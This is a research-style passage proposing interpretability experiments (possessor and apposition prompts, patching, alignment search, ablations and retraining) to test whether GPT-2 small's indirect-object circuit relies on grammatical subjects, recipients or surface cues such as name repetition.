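### The possessor test

A possessor such as "John" in "John's brother" can be the repeated name and the latest name without being the subject. The proposed test compares two endings to "When Mary and John went to the store,":

- **Possessor prompt:** "John's brother gave a drink to"
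- **Apposition prompt:** "John, her brother, gave a drink to"

Both prompts contain Mary once and John twice, in the same order. In the apposition prompt, "her brother" is a second description of John, so John gives the drink. In the possessor prompt, John's brother gives it, and John could well receive it.

Linguists describe the difference with a relation called c-command. In a syntax tree, words combine into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, and two phrases that combine directly are sisters. A phrase c-commands its sister and everything inside its sister. The subject of a clause is the sister of the predicate:

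- [John, her brother,] [gave a drink to …]
- [[John's] brother] [gave a drink to …]

In the apposition prompt, the whole subject refers to John, so a phrase referring to John c-commands whatever follows "to". In the possessor prompt, the subject still c-commands the predicate, but it refers to the brother. "John" is inside that subject as the sister of "brother", so it c-commands nothing in the predicate.

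English names obey a restriction that linguists call Principle C: a name can't normally refer to the same person as a phrase that c-commands it. This is why "John gave a drink to John" sounds as if there are two Johns, while "John's brother gave a drink to John" is fine with one. The subject c-commands everything else in its clause, so a name in the predicate can't normally refer back to the subject. (There are exceptions, such as "Only John voted for John".)

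The surface rules predict the same penalty on "John" in both prompts, because they don't depend on whether he is the subject or the giver. The subject rule predicts a much smaller penalty in the possessor prompt, because John isn't the subject there. The recipient rule also predicts a much smaller penalty in that prompt, because he isn't the giver.

GPT-2 small processes text from left to right and splits "John's" into "John" and "'s", so the two prompts are identical up to and including the second "John". Every vector the model computes up to that point is therefore identical too, including the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John". If the model treats John differently in the two prompts, the difference must arise from the tokens after his name.

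### A worked example with invented numbers

Let $\Delta_{\text{app}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{poss}}$ be the average logit differences, "Mary" minus "John", for the apposition and possessor prompts. Some of each may come from the wording and not from the second "John". To measure that part, the researcher replaces the second "John" with an unrelated name, as in "Tom's brother gave a drink to", and calls the result $\Delta^0$. The ratio of the two penalties on "John" is then

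$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{poss}}-\Delta^0_{\text{poss}}}{\Delta_{\text{app}}-\Delta^0_{\text{app}}}$$

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| If John is excluded because of | Δ app | Δ⁰ app | Δ poss | Δ⁰ poss | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surface cue | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| His role as subject | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Both | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.57 |

In the middle row, the penalty is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in the possessor prompt and 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8 in the apposition prompt, so $R$ is 0.4 / 2.8, or about 0.14. The model's odds in favour of "Mary" would fall from about 20 to 1 in the apposition prompt to less than 2 to 1 in the possessor prompt. An $R$ near 1 would count against the subject and recipient rules, and an $R$ near 0 against the three surface rules. The researcher should divide the averages, as here, instead of averaging the ratios of single prompts,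 because some pairs of names have logit differences close to zero even on standard prompts, and dividing by those would produce extreme, meaningless ratios.

A low $R$ could still have causes other than grammar, so the test needs four controls:

- **Sentence length.** The apposition prompt has two more tokens after the second "John". "John's much older brother" makes up the difference if each word is a single token.
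- **The possessive token.** GPT-2 small may have learnt only that "'s" after a name lifts the penalty. In "Mary and John are at the store. John's giving a drink to", the same token is short for "is", and John is the subject. The subject rule predicts a full penalty there and a small one after "John's brother is giving a drink to".
- **The nearest noun.** In "the brother of John gave a drink to", John stands right before the verb without being its subject. A model that excludes whichever name comes just before "gave" would penalise him there, while one that follows the subject rule would not.
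- **Pronouns as competing answers.** After "John's brother gave a drink to", a natural way to mention John is "him". If the model lowers the score of "John" for that reason, $R$ rises and hides the effect of the subject rule.

One way to handle pronouns is to count each one together with the name it stands for:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{Mary})+p(\text{her})}{p(\text{John})+p(\text{him})}$$

Unlike "him", "her" can also begin a phrase such as "her mother", so half the prompts should repeat a woman's name. The "her" in the apposition prompt is also a problem because it refers to Mary again after John is named. Comparing "John's plumber gave" with "John, a plumber, gave" avoids this extra reference.

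Most published work on how models handle binding, the part of grammar that includes Principle C, concerns words other than names. *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (2025) mentions English studies of reflexives such as "himself" and of the principle that stops "him" from referring to the subject of its own clause, but none on names. The nearest published test is in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026). Half of its binding sentences contain a possessor, as in "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where "herself" would be wrong because the girl is only the possessor. The other half have none, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself".

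GPT-2 preferred the right reflexive in 77.5% of all these pairs. Since the two halves are the same size, its accuracy on the possessor sentences could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. The score also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses c-command, because matching the reflexive to the nearest noun gives the right answer in both examples. This is why the possessor test needs phrases like "the brother of John".

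### Who ends up with the drink

The possessor test can't separate the subject rule from the recipient rule, because the brother is both the subject and the giver. A test of roles has to change who receives the drink while keeping the subject the same, as in "John gave a drink to Mary" and "John took a drink from Mary". Each sentence uses each name once, and the prompt then continues "The person who ended up with the drink was".

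These two sentences aren't enough, because a model could learn that the answer is the later name after "gave" and the earlier one after "took", or that it is the name after "to" and not the name after "from". Both shortcuts fail on passive sentences. Denning and colleagues point out that the same noun can be the subject of an active and a passive sentence but have opposite roles in them. For example, the tiger punches in "the tiger punched the panther" and gets punched in "the tiger was punched by the panther".

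| Sentence | Who has the drink | Name that isn't the subject | Name that isn't the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| John gave a drink to Mary | Mary | Mary | John |
| John took a drink from Mary | John | Mary | John |
| Mary was given a drink by John | Mary | John | Mary |
| Mary was robbed of a drink by John | John | John | Mary |

Avoiding the subject gives the right answer in two of the four sentences, and so does avoiding the latest name. If $D_1$ to $D_4$ are the logit differences, "Mary" minus "John", for the four rows, the effect of the role is

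$$\rho=\frac{D_1-D_2+D_3-D_4}{4}$$

A general preference for "Mary" cancels out of $\rho$, and so does a preference for whichever name comes first or last. The shortcut that ties "gave" to the later name and "took" to the earlier one also cancels. If it shifts every score by 1, it gives $D_1=1$, $D_2=-1$, $D_3=-1$ and $D_4=1$, so $\rho$ is zero.

The researcher should calculate $\rho$ for each set of four sentences as well as on average, because an average could hide a few verbs that the model handles well among many that it doesn't. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) makes a similar comparison for each item, using surprisal to measure how unexpected a verb is in a context where the roles make sense and in one where they don't. Using "robbed" in the active and "taken" in the passive for some sets would show whether the effect depends on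 particular verbs.

A $\rho$ clearly above zero, with active and passive sentences both contributing, would mean that GPT-2 small represents who receives something, because none of the other four rules produces that result. A $\rho$ near zero would count against the recipient rule only if the model can handle the question, which needs a separate check with a prompt such as "Mary has a drink and John has nothing. The person who ended up with the drink was".

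A positive result wouldn't show that GPT-2 small uses this knowledge to complete "John gave a drink to". The model could track recipients and still answer the standard prompts with a surface rule.

### Patching between different structures

To attribute any of this to the 26 heads, researchers would have to intervene on prompts that differ in structure. The simplest experiment would repeat Wang and colleagues' patching of the S-inhibition heads with one added donor sentence in which the repeated name is not the subject, because it was the subject in all of their donors.

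A new experiment would patch the S-inhibition heads from the possessor prompt into an apposition prompt of the same length. John's name and his place in the opening pair are the same in both prompts, so the formula for the place and name signals predicts a logit difference of 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30, almost the same as without patching. If the heads respond to whether John is the subject, the difference should fall well below the unpatched value, which would count against the surface rules as a description of these heads. If the difference does not change, that would count against a subject rule that works through these heads, though syntax could still affect the name movers by another route.

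If the difference does fall, the next step is to find where the grammatical information comes from. The researcher patches each head at each position from the apposition prompt into the possessor prompt and measures how much of the gap a component $c$ closes:

$$E_c=\frac{\Delta_{\text{poss},\,c\leftarrow\text{app}}-\Delta_{\text{poss}}}{\Delta_{\text{app}}-\Delta_{\text{poss}}}$$

A score of 0 means that patching the component has no effect, and 1 means that it closes the gap completely. If the model's output is about the same for both prompts, the denominator is close to zero and there is no difference to locate.

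The prompts are identical up to and including the second "John", so the search can skip those positions, and the S-inhibition heads read the same content from "John" in both prompts. The heads can differ only in how much they attend to that token, or in what they pick up from later words such as "brother". Their queries are the most interesting place to look, because the original comparison sentences couldn't have revealed a grammatical signal there.

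Kumon and Yanaka's study of filler-gap sentences suggests two precautions. The first is to vary the wording. They used several words for each filler so that their method wouldn't pick out a component that responds to one word, such as "who". A test of the indirect-object circuit could likewise mix "John's brother" with "the brother of John" and "the man behind John". The second is to reuse their control sentences about capital cities. A head that matters just as much in those sentences carries information across the sentence whether or not that information concerns a subject.

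### From actives to passives and clefts

Distributed alignment search, which looks for a single direction that carries a chosen feature, could test whether the model uses one representation of the subject across several constructions. The training pairs would be active sentences with the names swapped, such as "John, who was standing near Mary, gave a drink to" and "Mary, who was standing near John, gave a drink to". Half of the pairs should name the subject last, as in "Because he was standing near Mary, John gave a drink to", because otherwise the search could find a direction for the most recent name.

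The researcher then takes the direction's value from a sentence in which Mary is the subject and patches it into a passive, "John, who was standing near Mary, was given a drink by". The normal answer is "Mary". What happens next depends on what the direction represents:

| The direction represents | Answer in the passive after patching | Effect on the list "Mary, John, John," |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Changes to "John", since the subject is now Mary | None |
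| The giver | Stays "Mary", since the giver comes after "by" | None |
| A name to avoid, for any reason | Changes to "John" | Favours "John" |

The experiment includes the bare list because each of the five rules must ultimately produce a signal that marks which name to avoid. A direction that carries only this signal would transfer to passives even if it were unrelated to subjects. Since the list has no subject, an effect on it would reveal such a direction.

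In a cleft such as "it was John who gave a drink to", the subject of the main clause is "it", but John is still understood as the subject of "gave". A direction that represents the verb's subject should work in clefts, while one that represents the name at the start of the clause should work less well or not at all. Boguraev and colleagues' procedure, which leaves one construction out of training and uses 400 test sentences per construction, would suit actives, passives and clefts, with number agreement as a control. The test sentences need new names and verbs because trained directions can depend on the vocabulary of the training sentences.

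Transfer to clefts, with no effect on the list, would be evidence against all three surface rules. Results on the passives would then distinguish a rule based on the subject from one based on the giver. Failure to transfer would be less informative, because a model could apply the subject rule through a different direction in each construction.

### Removing the known heads

Ablating the circuit's heads on the new prompts would show which of them the model needs when no name repeats. In "John, who was standing near Mary, gave a drink to", for example, the duplicate-token heads have nothing to detect. If removing the S-inhibition heads still weakens a preference for "Mary", they must be suppressing John for some reason other than repetition, which would count against the unique-name and position rules. If the preference survives, something other than those heads produces it.

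In the "he gave" prompt, unlike in the usual prompt, the repeated name is the correct answer. If repetition counts against a name, removing the duplicate-token heads should make the model favour "Mary" more in this prompt and less in the possessor prompt.

Backup head 9.7 is worth testing separately because it may track the subjects of clauses. On the recency prompts, it should attend to John if it tracks subjects and to Mary if it tracks the latest name. Checking its attention would take a few minutes.

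The averages that replace a head's output should be taken over both possessor and apposition prompts, so that they don't carry information about who the subject is. The researcher should also ablate the heads at every position, because ablating them only at the second "John" would leave the signal about a second "Mary" intact.

Researchers repeating the ablations in another model would first need to check what its heads do. Haklay and colleagues looked again at a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work on this task had labelled a previous-token head. In 150 passages of ordinary text, it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time.

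### Training text in which repetition is uninformative

A retraining experiment would test whether a model needs the statistics of repeated names to learn the task. In ordinary text, a name that has just been repeated as the subject seldom comes after "to" in the same clause. Two kinds of edit could remove the connection with repetition while leaving the grammar intact:

- Change a repeated subject to a pronoun, so that "John gave a drink to Mary" becomes "he gave a drink to Mary".
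- Change a pronoun to a repeated name where the grammar allows it, so that "John's brother gave a drink to him" becomes "John's brother gave a drink to John".

Suppose the text has 100 places where either a repeated name or an unrepeated one could come after "to", and the unrepeated name comes next in 80 of them (the numbers are invented). Thirty edits of the first kind remove 30 of the 80, and 30 edits of the second kind add 30 to the other 20, so each outcome now occurs 50 times. Repetition no longer predicts the next name, but the subject of a clause still never reappears as that clause's recipient.

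Yao and colleagues' work on datives provides most of the procedure, including a way to compensate for sentences that the parser misses. An experiment on names would replace the parser with a program that links each pronoun to the person it refers to, and such programs also make mistakes.

*Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) altered links between sentences only in the text given to models after training. Hiding these links lowered predictive power by up to 42.4%, but the altered text also differed slightly from the models' training data. The study proposes training models from scratch on altered text as future work.

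Edits to training text also have side effects. Yang and colleagues removed certain questions from theirs. They suspect that this raised the share of questions with "wanna", which may be why some models got better at those. A control text should therefore contain the same number of edits, placed so that repetition remains informative.

If a model trained on the balanced text still prefers "Mary" after "John gave a drink to", but not after "John's brother gave a drink to", it has learnt something close to the subject rule without help from repetition. If the preference disappears from both prompts while the control model keeps it, the unique-name rule better explains what such models normally learn. Neither result would show directly what the original GPT-2 small does, because it learnt from ordinary text. A model may also fail to learn the subject rule because its corpus is too small. In Yang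 and colleagues' study, models with GPT-2's architecture trained on 50 million words scored only 65.1% on binding without direct examples and 62.1% with them, where guessing gives 50%.

### What a null result would leave open

GPT-2 small may fail some of these tests for reasons unrelated to the rule in question. This is most likely in the role test, which requires the model to answer a question. Mueller and colleagues report that GPT-2 small does well on their indirect-object prompts but gets only 6% on multiple-choice questions that ask for information stated in the prompt, such as the colour of a box. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model evidently can't use the format. Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B score 100% on the same questions. A $\rho$ of zero in GPT-2 small would therefore be evidence against the recipient rule only if the model passed the simpler check about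 who has a drink.

A null result on the possessor test would be more informative, since its prompts are almost as simple as the standard ones. In the "Mary Park" experiment, the change in logit difference had a standard deviation of 0.84 between pairs. With similar variation, 128 pairs would be enough to estimate the average to within about 0.15, which is small compared with a penalty of around 3. If $R$ were near 1 with the controls in place, GPT-2 small would almost certainly not be relying on the subject rule for these prompts, though it could still represent subjects and use them for agreement.

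An experiment on GPT-2 small would also reveal little about larger models. Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more text. Running the same prompts on Qwen-2.5 or Gemma-2 would show whether a capable model follows the subject or the recipient, but not what the 26 heads in GPT-2 small do.
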